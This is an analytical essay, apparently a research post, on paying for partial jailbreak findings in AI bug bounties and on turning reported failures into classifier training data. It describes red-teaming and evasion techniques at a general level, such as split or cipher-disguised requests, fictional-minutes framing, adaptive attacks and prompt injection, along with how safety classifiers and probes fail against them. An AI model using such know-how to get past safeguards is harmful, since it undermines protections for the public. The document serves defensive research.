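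The reports got better after payments ended, but AI tools were also improving over the same months. Maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, which suggests that the tools caused much of the improvement. Ending payments didn't reduce the volume of reports, so a developer that refuses to pay for partial jailbreaks may still receive many reports of them.

Jailbreak programmes have some advantages over curl. A developer can confirm from its own logs that an exchange took place, and an automated grader can do a first check, although graders make mistakes and would make more of them with a large number of submissions. Anthropic also selected the participants in its first campaign and set aside only about a quarter of their reports.

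### Flooding and hoarding

Tools for limiting bad reports predate the AI problem. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) describes two that HackerOne has used with some success. One admits only researchers with a good enough ratio of valid to invalid reports, and the other caps how many reports a person can send in a given period. Reputation works on people who have one to lose, but Stenberg found that it did little against newcomers, who could start again under another name.

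A refundable deposit would work on newcomers too. Suppose an unskilled user has a 1% chance of getting a $2,000 partial award with a machine-written report that costs nothing to produce. Each report is worth $20 on average, so people will send many. If the programme takes a $25 deposit and returns it only for valid reports, the same report loses money on average. A competent researcher with an even chance of success would lose an average of $12.50 in deposits on a report worth an average of $1,000. Stenberg considered a deposit hostile to the openness of a free-software project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for handling one. Those objections are weaker for an AI company that already bills its users, but OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on selecting participants instead.

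Selecting which researchers can take part keeps out most of the excess submissions, but it also excludes capable people who have no track record. The Effective Altruism Forum post proposes a test environment, free of sensitive information, where newcomers could demonstrate their skill. Selection can also encourage researchers to hoard findings in the hope of earning more for them later.

A small private programme removes some of the competition that would make people report promptly. Under a proposal by Andy Ozment, which Maillart and colleagues describe, the reward for a bug starts low and rises steadily until someone reports it, and only the first reporter gets paid. If the reward rises by $100 a day and there is a 2% daily risk that a rival reports first, a researcher gains on average by waiting until the reward reaches about $5,000. With fewer competitors and a daily risk of 0.5%, the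 researcher gains by waiting until it reaches about $20,000.

OpenAI doubled its main biology jailbreak prize in July 2026, though jailbreak bounties don't raise their prizes every day. A researcher who had found a complete break in June would have gained $25,000 by waiting to report it, if it still worked and nobody else had reported it. Waiting also leaves the weakness open to attackers for longer.

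The most direct remedy for hoarding is to credit a partial award towards a later full one. The researcher reports at once, receives $2,000, and collects the remaining $23,000 if the same technique later becomes a complete break. If the first report also establishes priority over rivals, the threshold for carrying on returns to 8.7%, and the developer hears about the weakness weeks earlier. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions such a credit in its public terms. The nearest thing was the single resubmission Anthropic allowed in its first campaign. Several campaigns have also had closing dates, which limit how long researchers can hold back a finding.

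### Splitting and near-duplicates

Whether researchers earn more by splitting a finding depends on the pay schedule. In the $24,000 illustration, a technique that answers six questions earns $18,000 under the proportional schedule, whether it arrives as one report or as three reports of two answers each. If the programme adds a flat $500 for every valid report, splitting the finding into three earns an extra $1,000. Under the squared schedule, one report earns $13,500 and three earn a total of only $4,500, so researchers have no financial reason to split.

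A steep schedule has the opposite weakness, because it rewards bundling. Two unrelated tricks that each get three questions answered would earn $3,375 apiece if reported separately, but $13,500 in total if the researcher could pass them off as one technique. The programme then needs a rule for what counts as a single technique. OpenAI requires one prompt for all the questions, though a long prompt can contain more than one trick.

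Near-duplicates are old techniques with small changes, and AI tools make them easy to produce. Stenberg noticed that curl now gets very detailed duplicates of a kind people would not have written. The usual remedy is to pay only for novelty. Google's reviewers merge bugs that trace back to the same underlying problem, and Anthropic pays only for new techniques. Novelty is harder to judge in a jailbreak because there may be no single fault to trace. One test is to block the first technique and see whether the second still works.

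Strict novelty rules hurt honest researchers who report a finding second, and fear of coming second pushes people to submit early. The rules also discard useful information, because if three people independently find the same jailbreak in a week, attackers will probably find it too. Developers who track ordinary software bugs similarly encourage repeat reports, because a second report helps confirm the first. A small payment for independent rediscovery might be worth its cost, but it would tempt researchers to share a finding with friends and have each of them report it.

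### Cover for misuse

A participant might also enrol to obtain dangerous information, using the bounty as an excuse. Partial awards make that excuse slightly more believable, because a long run of incomplete attempts looks like normal work. Anthropic screens applicants and has switched from credits to a single designated model, which makes such misuse harder but doesn't rule it out.

Developers could also reduce how much harmful output participants need to produce by asking researchers to demonstrate a technique on only one or two questions. The developer's staff would then run it on the rest and calculate the award. Because the researcher couldn't adapt the technique to each question, awards would probably be lower for methods that need skilled adjustment.

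### Paying for time

Paying researchers for their time removes the reason to split findings, and much of the reason to hoard them, because their income no longer depends on how many reports they file or when. It also suits work whose most useful part is the hardest to measure, which is the situation Holmström and Milgrom describe. Contracted red-teaming already works this way. Google occasionally gives grants to leading bug hunters, and Wang and colleagues report that a large grant in December 2024 drew top researchers away from its regular bounty.

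The drawback of paying for time is that someone has to decide whose time to buy, and a good partial finding is useful evidence for that decision. Suppose a developer pays $2,000 for the finding and then offers another $2,000 for 40 more hours on the same technique. The researcher no longer has a financial reason to stop. If the chance of completing the break is 10%, the developer spends an average of $20,000 on time per complete break, in addition to the prize. At 2% it spends $100,000, so the offer makes sense only for the most promising findings.

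## How a report becomes training material

A bounty report contains a handful of conversations and an account of how the researcher produced them. The developer has to expand the report into hundreds or thousands of labelled examples to build a defence that works on more than those exact conversations. Badly chosen examples can make a classifier worse by training it to block harmless requests that look like the attack.

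*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns failures into training material for a classifier sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Sangfor learns of these failures from customers, internal red-teaming, research papers and online forums, but a bounty report could follow much the same path. The results are the company's own.

### The path step by step

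The developer's staff first rerun the reported prompts to see whether the failure recurs. They then check the logs to find which layer failed, because that determines the remedy. If the input classifier scored a harmful prompt as harmless, it needs to be trained on examples of such prompts. If a classifier flagged the answer but the software let the text through anyway, as in Anthropic's first bounty, engineers fix the software and no training is needed. Some reports expose a limit that more examples can't remove. When red-teamers disguised answers in ways that nobody could decode without seeing the prompt, Anthropic switched to a classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer.

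Next, the staff describe the technique separately from the topic the researcher used it on. At Sangfor, they write a description and collect at least 30 examples, and a language model derives rewriting rules from these. For a technique that put requests into classical Chinese, the rules covered archaic vocabulary, grammatical particles and sentence structure. The system then applies the rules to plain requests spanning ten categories of harm, so a technique tried on only one topic can produce training examples in all ten.

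Each plain request is already labelled harmful or harmless, and the rewritten version gets the same label. Because rewriting can change a request's meaning, another model checks every label using instructions written for that rewriting technique. A typical batch has about 4,000 examples, split evenly between harmful and harmless and between Chinese and English.

The harmless half of the examples stops the classifier from learning that classical Chinese is dangerous in itself. Most of these examples are ordinary requests in the new style, but 20–30% are deliberately close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. When the failure is a new harmful topic, all the harmless examples are close to that boundary. For gambling, they include material that discourages people from betting.

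Leaving these look-alikes out of the training data could make a classifier refuse many more ordinary requests. If one in 1,000 ordinary requests used the same format as a reported attack, a classifier that blocked the format outright would add 0.1 percentage points to the refusal rate. That is twice the 0.05% refusal rate that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports for its production system.

Sangfor retrains its classifier from the original base model each time, using the data it has kept from every round. This helps the classifier keep detecting earlier attacks, and lets the company discard a bad round without lasting damage. Ming and colleagues grade the result by F1, a score that falls both when the classifier misses attacks and when it blocks harmless requests. The new version goes live if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier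 one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates more data. Anything in between gets a further stage of training that penalises missed attacks more heavily than wrongly blocked requests.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language that the models generating its data handled poorly.

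Retraining also changes a classifier's scores, so the old blocking threshold may no longer work well. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers. They chose the combination that caught the most jailbreaks within limits on false positives, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations.

Finally, the developer tests the new version on held-out attacks and ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues built a set of 5,681 jailbreak attempts using techniques and text transformations they had kept out of training. They also examined false positives by subject, because an average can hide a high rate in one subject. Their classifiers caused few extra refusals on general traffic, but they blocked another 3.4% of users' chemistry conversations and flagged 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions.

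### The Constitutional Classifiers recipe

Anthropic's training method starts from written rules instead of reported attacks. The company calls these rules a constitution, and they list the kinds of content a classifier should block or allow. For example, the constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals or producing them at scale, but permits school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking.

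The permitted list also includes unrelated topics and harmful requests outside chemistry, such as help with a phishing scam. Other safeguards handle those requests, and including them trains this classifier to flag only chemical weapons. Removing any of these groups from the training data made the classifiers worse. Data generated from the permitted list as a whole improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that can recognise harmless chemistry can use a lower blocking threshold without producing too many false positives.

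The rules become training data in four stages.

1. A model without safeguards writes questions covering every category on both lists, then answers them.
2. Another model removes any refusals, since even a model without safeguards occasionally declines.
3. The developer multiplies the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the standing instructions given to the model, and applying known jailbreak techniques singly or in combination.
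4. In automated red-teaming, a model reads descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks. It first outlines a long conversation and then fills in each part.

A bounty report fits most naturally into stages 3 and 4, as a new transformation or a new description. Either can apply one researcher's idea to every topic in the constitution. Sharma and colleagues say this flexibility let them adapt quickly to weaknesses they noticed during development, without collecting data by hand.

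Many of the apparently successful attacks from automated red-teaming produced harmful-looking answers that didn't address the question, a problem that also applies to partial findings. When Sharma and colleagues trained on these attacks, the classifiers performed worse and refused too many harmless requests. They therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped sufficiently with those of a model without safeguards. To balance the attacks, they added a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

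Even then, the attacks and their harmless counterparts generally made up less than 2% of the training examples. The team left them out of its chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories and blurred the boundary. So a few extra conversations from a bounty are unlikely to matter much by themselves. Their value depends on whether they reveal a technique that the developer can apply to the rest of the data.

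### How the output classifier learns

The output classifier has to judge an answer while the main model is still writing it. During training, it sees complete answers labelled harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0), and adjusts itself to reduce a measure of error called the loss. For an answer of T tokens, the loss is

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1 to T.

Here p_k is the classifier's estimate, after reading the first k tokens, of the probability that the whole answer is harmful. The binary cross-entropy term, L_BCE, compares this estimate with the label. It equals −ln p_k for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p_k) for a harmless one. For a harmful answer, an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss and an estimate of 0.1 adds about 2.30, so the term penalises confident mistakes heavily.

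The sum covers every prefix (the first token, the first two tokens, and so on), so a 500-token answer gives the classifier 500 predictions to get right. This rewards it for recognising a harmful answer early. The other term, L_NTP, is weighted by λ and measures how well the classifier still predicts the next token. It acts as a regulariser, which discourages the classifier from fitting its new task too narrowly.

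Sharma and colleagues also changed how they calculated p_k during training. At first, they used the classifier's score at each token separately, which keeps training stable because every token contributes. They then gradually switched to the highest score so far, finishing the switch three-quarters of the way through training. The highest score better reflects real use, because once the system has stopped an answer, a lower score on a later token can't restart it.

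### Linear probes

A linear probe is a much cheaper classifier that reuses work the main model has already done. As the model processes each token, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b).

Here, ψ_t is the set of activations at token t, W is the set of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The number inside the brackets is called a logit, and a positive logit means the probe's estimated probability of harm is above 50%.

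*Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe needs two changes to work well on unfinished answers. It averages its logits over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word can't trigger a block. The loss also weights each token in proportion to the exponential of its averaged logit, so tokens that the probe scores as more harmful count more.

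Suppose a harmful answer has a harmless opening with a logit of −3 and a dangerous passage with a logit of +2. Each token in the dangerous passage counts e⁵, or about 148, times as much as one in the opening, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with little penalty. Under ordinary cross-entropy, if half the answers with that opening were harmful, the probe would learn to give the opening a 50% probability of harm.

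In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers, the probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. In the production system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier.

A probe should take little compute to retrain after a new report, and training on more than about a quarter of the available data brought no improvement. But a probe depends on one model's activations, so each new model needs a new probe.

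### Rapid Response and its successors

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested how much a developer could learn from very few examples. They took six published jailbreak strategies and assumed that the developer had seen one or a few successful uses of each. In a step they call jailbreak proliferation, a language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each strategy, aimed at different harmful requests.

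The best of the five methods tested for using these imitations was to retrain an input classifier on them and on harmless prompts, then reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same. With only one example of each attack strategy to work from, this method reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. It reduced the success rate of altered versions, such as the same trick with a different code or an added disguise, by 93.6%.

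Generating variants accounted for much of the improvement. When the classifier trained only on copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks in the combined tests still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on all the variants. Another method, which filtered prompts by text pattern, worked well against the original strategies but much less well against altered versions, presumably because the filters matched wording that an attacker could change.

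These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The attacks targeted GPT-4o and two small open models, and the safety classifier was an early version of Meta's Llama Guard. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, and named bug bounties as one way to find them sooner. They cautioned that rapid response is inadequate where a single answer can cause serious harm, because the defence arrives only after somebody has found the attack.

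Later work mostly tries to automate the discovery of failures as well. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for prompts unlike those in its training data and updates the classifier on them. Against most of the attacks tested, it reached its best performance within 2 to 38 update steps, with a median of two. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on two new kinds of misinformation, it never adapted, because the requests looked like ordinary text. Human reports are most useful for failures like these, which automatic detection misses.

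*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector on one month of human-labelled data and found that its performance declined over the next nine months. Regularly retraining the detector on its own labels let it adapt, because real jailbreaks changed slowly. A developer can therefore keep up with gradual change largely by using its own traffic. Sudden change is harder to handle, since a detector that confidently labels a new attack harmless would repeat the mistake after being retrained on that label. An outside report can supply the correct label.

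*GuardrailAgent* (2026) keeps a library of known attacks instead of retraining, and updates it by searching for new datasets and research papers. Such a search wouldn't find a technique reported under a non-disclosure agreement, so the developer would have to add it to the library.

### Training the classifier or the main model

A developer could instead train the main model to refuse the reported attacks. Sharma and colleagues describe this as a common way to train leading models, including Claude and Llama 3. But in their early experiments, what the model learned did not transfer reliably, for example from ordinary text to code, which was one reason they built separate classifiers.

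A separate classifier is also easier to update, because the developer can retrain and replace it without changing how the main model writes, reasons or handles unrelated requests. Sangfor's classifier has only 1.7 billion parameters, and retraining it takes about six hours on eight processors. Retraining a large commercial model would take far more computation and would require new tests of everything else the model does.

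Sharma and colleagues found that a classifier learned best when trained from a base model with no safety training. Safety training seems to teach a model a broad notion of harm that conflicts with the narrower rules in a constitution. For instance, a model trained to avoid any discussion of explosives would have trouble learning to flag explosives only when they are connected with chemical weapons.

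Training the main model is still worthwhile as an extra layer of defence. It may also be the better response to failures without an attacker, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, because there is no jailbreak for an input classifier to recognise.

### What partial findings add

A near miss can show the developer which layer of its defences still works, whereas a complete break means that every layer failed at once. If a technique gets past refusal training and the input classifier on all eight questions, and only the output classifier stops it, the developer knows that its protection depends on a single component. It can then strengthen the earlier layers before anyone finds a way around the last one.

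Near misses can also supply examples close to the decision boundary, which are the most useful for training a classifier. Before each round of training, Sangfor's system runs the current classifier on every example eight times. It keeps every example the classifier gets wrong even once or classifies with an average confidence of 80% or less, but only some of the easy ones.

A classifier needs some easy training examples as well as difficult ones. In two tests, training on only the difficult examples gave F1 scores of about 90 and 89. Adding back some easy ones, mostly from the class (harmful or harmless) that the classifier already handled well, raised both scores to above 98. Ming and colleagues explain that the difficult examples come mostly from one class, so a classifier trained on them alone remains lopsided.

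Developers don't need to buy boundary examples either, since Sangfor generates its own and any developer's logs are full of blocked attempts. But the logs don't show what the sender intended. A bounty participant is trying to answer a known question, and the report explains the method, while an anonymous user who sends a similar prompt might be a novelist or a chemistry student. The explanation is therefore probably worth more to the developer than the conversations.

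A partial finding may also be part of a future complete break. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas et al., 2026) analysed 32 jailbreak papers published over two years. It found that combinations of a few skills from earlier attacks could explain most of an unseen attack, and that the explanations improved as the collection of skills grew. Training on combinations of skills made models more robust against unseen attacks, and the range of skills mattered as well as the amount of data.

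If this is right, a trick that gets only two questions answered could still be useful. The developer can combine it with known tricks and train on the result before an attacker tries the same combination. However, published attacks may overlap more than secret ones, since researchers build on one another's papers.

The value of a partial finding depends heavily on whether its technique is new. Peng and colleagues got most of their improvement from one example of each strategy, which suggests that a tenth report of the same technique would add little to the training data.

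### What partial findings lack

Partial findings often lack a reliable label. In Anthropic's first bounty, for example, some reworded questions scored well. If a developer labelled those questions as harmful, it would train its classifier to block ordinary science.

One possible solution is soft labels, which give a probability of harm instead of a yes or no. *Constitutional Classifiers++* trained its probes on soft labels from a larger classifier and found that these labels worked about as well as hard ones. But a report is most useful when it shows that a classifier was wrong, and using the same classifier to label the report would reproduce the error. Someone with relevant expertise would have to label at least a few examples.

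A partial finding also doesn't prove that the technique could cause real harm. The developer can check by trying the technique with more questions on a model without safeguards. If the answers are still useless, the technique may not be worth including in the training data.

A dishonest participant could also submit misleading examples to make the classifier worse. Sangfor requires a person to confirm each new threat before training begins, partly to make this kind of tampering harder.

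### An invented example

In this invented example, a researcher finds that a model will discuss some forbidden chemistry when asked to write the minutes of an imaginary committee meeting. On a test of eight questions, two answers pass the rubric, three are not detailed enough to pass, and the output classifier blocks the remaining three before anything harmful appears.

The developer sees in the logs that the input classifier let all eight prompts through, and decides to retrain it. All eight can go into the training set as harmful, even the three that produced only near misses, because each clearly contains a forbidden question. The answers are less clear-cut. An expert judges the two passing answers and one of the thin ones to be harmful, and sets aside the other two as too vague to label.

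Staff then describe the technique in general terms and have a language model write 400 variants, covering ten topics in four languages with ten wordings each. They test the variants on a model without safeguards and keep the 280 that get an answer to the original question. They add 280 harmless prompts, of which 200 are ordinary minutes and 80 are close to the boundary.

| Example | Label | Purpose |
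|---|---|---|
| Minutes in which a committee works through a forbidden question | Harmful | Teaches the classifier to recognise the technique |
| The same technique on another forbidden topic, in another language | Harmful | Stops the classifier from relying on particular words |
| Minutes of a parish council discussing a car park | Harmless | Shows that the format is acceptable |
| Minutes of a factory safety committee reviewing rules for storing chemicals | Harmless | Shows that the format and a chemical topic can appear together harmlessly |

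The staff keep one language out of training. If the examples are spread evenly across the languages, this leaves 420 for training and 140 for testing. They also write 100 held-out attacks in a different format, a radio play.

At the old threshold, the retrained classifier blocks 97% of the attacks in the held-out language, but it flags 0.14% of ordinary traffic, above the company's limit of 0.10%. Raising the threshold brings false positives within the limit but lowers the block rate to 90%. The classifier blocks only 60% of the radio plays. It has learned to recognise committee minutes better than the general trick of hiding a request in a conversation between characters, so the next training batch should include several kinds of dialogue.

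### Documented use and permission

Public evidence that developers train on bounty reports in this way is limited. Two examples from Anthropic involve similar data but not training. It has documented using prompts from its first bounty to test different versions of its safeguards, and for a later system it used internal red-teaming data to set one classifier's threshold.

The closest thing to an acknowledgement is in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which reports that its probes were tested only on data from red-teamers whose exchanges were "never used for classifier training". This implies that Anthropic trained on exchanges from other red-teamers, but it doesn't reveal whether those red-teamers were bounty participants or how many of their findings were partial. The later campaigns introduced explicit terms on data storage and use, which may give Anthropic permission to train on reports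 but don't show that it has done so.

Anthropic built a new classifier after Amazon's findings about Fable 5. This is the clearest link between an outside report and retraining, but the findings did not come through a bounty. A developer could measure what partial reports contribute by training two otherwise identical classifiers, one with the reports and one without, and comparing them on held-out attacks. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.

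## Whether training on reported failures stops new ones

The nearest substitute for that comparison is a series of red-teaming results that Anthropic published in January 2026 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The results cover four successive safeguard systems, and attacks on the oldest led to a design change. They bear on the third premise in the case for paying, that developers can turn partial findings into defences that hold against other attacks. They are encouraging, but they give little evidence of how much of the improvement came from training on reports.

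### Four generations of classifiers

Testers bypassed the oldest system, which had separate input and output classifiers. Some split a harmful request into pieces and hid them in harmless material, so that the input classifier missed it. Others disguised the answer so that the output classifier couldn't recognise it without seeing the question.

Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the whole conversation as context. The model tends to reassemble a scattered request while answering, which often makes the request recognisable. Two later systems kept the design but reduced the compute it needed by screening all traffic first, with a small classifier in the two-stage system and a linear probe in the production system.

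| System | High-risk findings | Red-teaming queries | Findings per thousand queries | Refusals on live traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

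The rate of high-risk findings (those with more than five passes out of eight) fell by over half after the redesign. Refusals on live traffic also fell, so Anthropic didn't gain the extra robustness by blocking more requests.

Discovery times show no steady trend. Complete breaks took an average of 27 hours against the oldest system, and the only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk findings took an average of 33 hours against the two-stage system, and the only one against the production system took 30 hours. Anthropic points out that the quickest high-risk finding took longer against the production system than against any of the other three.

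### Limits of the series

The counts are small, and if the two-classifier system and the exchange classifier were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still arise about one time in four. The two-stage and production systems, in the last two rows, are even harder to tell apart. If the production system had the same rate of high-risk findings as the two-stage system, testers would have expected to make 1.7 such findings against it, and would have made one or none about 48% of the time.

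The three later systems together had eight findings in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. Chance alone would produce a split that favourable only about 4.5% of the time, so this is better evidence that something improved. But most of the added queries come from the two later tests, and by then Anthropic had replaced four of the eight questions and cut the payment for less universal attacks. The lower payment gave a researcher with six answers less reason to write them up, so the number of high-risk findings could have fallen even if the classifiers had stayed the same. The practice questions that Anthropic handed out should have had the opposite effect. These changes make it hard to tell whether the classifiers improved, and the comparison with the fewest changes has too few findings to settle it.

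These calculations also treat findings as independent, although one researcher with a good method may produce several. The rate also depends on how people work, because someone using automated tools sends far more queries per hour than someone typing. A shift towards automation would therefore lower the rate even if the classifier stayed the same. The guarded model changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, though Anthropic argues that this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the robustness. Outside experts also found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system that the bounty missed.

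Anthropic did no special training for the exchange classifier, which is the most important limit on this evidence. It gave its existing input classifier the answer as well as the input. The first drop in the rate, if it is real, therefore came from an engineering change and can't be used to estimate what training on reported attacks achieves. The drop suggests that a report can be worth paying for even when it never becomes training data, because Anthropic's engineers needed to understand why the attacks worked, and a few good examples can show that.

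### Blocking the reported technique

A developer that trains on a report might claim that the training stops the reported technique, variants of it, or even unrelated techniques. Each claim needs different evidence, and the third needs more than the first.

Developers can usually block the specific technique reported, as Anthropic did in over 99% of cases with the one Amazon found in Fable 5. But some known techniques still work. Zhu and colleagues tested their 28 jailbreaks, many of them from bounty reports, on 25 harmful prompts against Anthropic's deployed biology classifier. Most almost never got through, but elaborate ciphers evaded the classifier on 52–92% of prompts, and one technique aimed at the classifier did so on 84% for two of the three models tested.

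These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because an exchange counts as evasion even if the model's answer is useless, and the ciphers reduce the model's accuracy by about a third. The test also doesn't show whether Anthropic had tried to block these techniques and failed, or had decided blocking them would cause too many false positives. Either way, a developer can know about a technique, and may even have paid for it, but not have stopped it.

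### Blocking variants

There is good evidence that trained defences block variants of known attacks, as long as the attacks are fixed in advance. Peng and colleagues blocked most altered attacks, but they had chosen the alterations themselves. Sharma and colleagues set a harder test with held-out attacks, some entirely new and some designed to get past classifiers. With classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of these attempts, compared with 14% without them. Larger classifiers did better, as did those trained on more data or, in general, on more kinds of transformation.

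Protection against new attacks also depends on which techniques a defence is trained on. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) describes a defence trained on techniques from two or three of five published attack methods and then tested on others. Some combinations gave strong protection against unfamiliar attacks, and others gave much less. Two new techniques that earn the same bounty may therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for training, and it is hard to tell beforehand which will generalise.

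When an attack fails, attackers change it and try again, which fixed tests don't measure. Google DeepMind measured the difference this makes in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The company trained Gemini 2.5 on many thousands of successful prompt injections, which are planted texts that hijack an AI agent. It then replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks that automated tools had optimised against the previous model. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%.

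The researchers next let the tools optimise new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. In a type of email task included in the training data, the best attack succeeded 53.6% of the time, down from 99.8% against the older model. In a calendar task left out of training, the best attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time, down from 100%. They acknowledge that the replayed prompts alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness.

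Training helped on average. Across three attack methods and both tasks, success fell by about 47 percentage points, and one method stopped working on the calendar task. Training may have helped more than this drop shows, because models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to hijack, and the newer model may have started out that way. But an attacker can use whichever method works best. Google used the same three methods in training and testing, and describes the protection against other methods as "unquantifiable". On the calendar task, adding a written warning to the newer model's prompt reduced the best attack's success from 94.6% to 6.2%. Most of that protection came from the warning, since the same warning limited the attack to 10.8% on the older model, which hadn't had the training.

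### Blocking unrelated techniques

Ordinary jailbreaks from 2023 suggest that new techniques often resemble old ones. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a detector that wasn't retrained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and still only 5.5% nine months later, even though people had kept inventing and sharing new ones. However, the study assumes that these people didn't know about the detector and weren't trying to evade it.

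Defences do much worse against adaptive attackers, who tailor their methods to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attackers' success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Three of the 12 relied on training against known attacks. One of these let through 2% of attacks on a standard test but 96% once the attacker adapted, and another stopped none. Of four classifiers that screen for attacks, three let through more than 90% and the fourth 71%.

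These results don't transfer directly to a commercial system. The automated attacker could see each screening classifier's confidence score, which a bounty participant normally can't, and Nasr and colleagues didn't tightly limit computing power. They wanted to know whether anyone could break the defences at all. A developer may also care about how long an attack takes, because offline monitoring has more chances to detect a slow one.

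Later results are similar. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done best on fixed attacks. It attributes part of the problem to training examples that cover too few attack strategies. This partly supports paying for partial findings that use new strategies, since training on them would widen the coverage. But Nasr and colleagues doubt that any fixed collection of attacks is enough. In their view, training gives meaningful robustness only when the developer keeps generating new attacks against the model as it trains, and then only against the types of attack generated.

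The evidence therefore supports the third premise for variants of a reported technique and for casual attackers who reuse what others have shared, but not for a skilled attacker who studies the new defence.

### False positives and spoiled tests

Anthropic's series shows that a stronger defence need not refuse more harmless requests, although the company's Fable 5 classifier did. Some of the published evidence on these refusals is also too favourable. In Peng and colleagues' tests, all five methods raised refusals of harmless prompts, the best one only slightly. But they used harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, both for training and for measuring refusals. They acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to that collection, so refusals could rise more on other traffic.

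Many of the attacks that got past the classifiers in Nasr and colleagues' study read like ordinary office messages, and the classifiers could not have flagged them without blocking many more genuine messages. Training on a bounty report of such an attack could make the product worse, even if the report was accurate and new.

Once a classifier has been trained on an attack, blocking it again is weak evidence that the classifier will block attacks it hasn't seen. A developer therefore has to keep some attacks out of training, and how it chooses them affects what the test can show. Sharma and colleagues held out particular techniques. *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested its probes on attacks from people whose attacks weren't in the training data, and the best probe let through about 1.4% of them. This is a weaker test of generalisation than holding out techniques, because two people can learn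 the same trick from the same forum. *JailbreaksOverTime* held out attacks from later months, which comes closest to testing what a developer wants to know, whether training on this month's reports will stop next month's attacks.

Tests can also become less informative without entering the training data. When Anthropic combined its classifiers in pairs, it chose the weights that minimised attack success on the test set itself. Equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair, so this probably made little difference. But a developer that makes many such choices using one test set will gradually fit its system to that set. Anthropic warns of this risk with synthetic tests and recommends regular human red-teaming as a check.

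Leaving a universal jailbreak out of training to use as a test is hard to justify if it leaves the live system open to attack. The developer can avoid this by training the live classifier on the jailbreak and a second classifier without it, used only for measurement, though this requires another training run. Partial findings are easier to hold back. If a technique works on two questions and produces answers with little detail, leaving it out of training for a few months carries little risk. A developer could buy some partial findings mainly to use as tests.

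### What paid outsiders still add

In 2025, people were still better than machines at breaking defences. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded every time. Counting any participant's success favours the humans, but a bounty programme also needs only one of many people to succeed.

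The gap has probably narrowed. Zhu and colleagues tested an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which searches for text that gets a harmful question past the classifier. One run against Anthropic's deployed classifiers produced 135 such texts, and the attack evaded the classifier on 92–100% of harmful prompts while reducing the models' accuracy by less than 5%. None of the other jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, combined high evasion with such a small loss of accuracy. Human experts designed the method, but rerunning it takes much less skill. The experts who broke the two-stage system also used automated tools.

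Automated attack searches keep the attempts that come closest to succeeding and improve them. If a defence blocks every attempt equally, the search cannot tell which ones to improve. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a defence against prompt injection, reports that an adaptive attack tool received no useful signal for this reason, and does not count the tool's failure as evidence that the defence is robust.

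Google's researchers had trouble scoring attempts that partly worked. In some, the model prepared an email to the attacker but left a placeholder where the private information should have gone. The researchers couldn't tell whether such an attack was worth developing further.

Human red-teamers are most useful in these situations, since a person can guess why an attempt nearly worked and change the approach completely. A person's partial finding might give an automated search the starting point it lacked. If so, a developer could pay for a technique that answers two questions and use its own computers to test whether the technique can be extended to eight. People also test the whole product, so they can find faults outside the classifier, such as the software error in Anthropic's first bounty.

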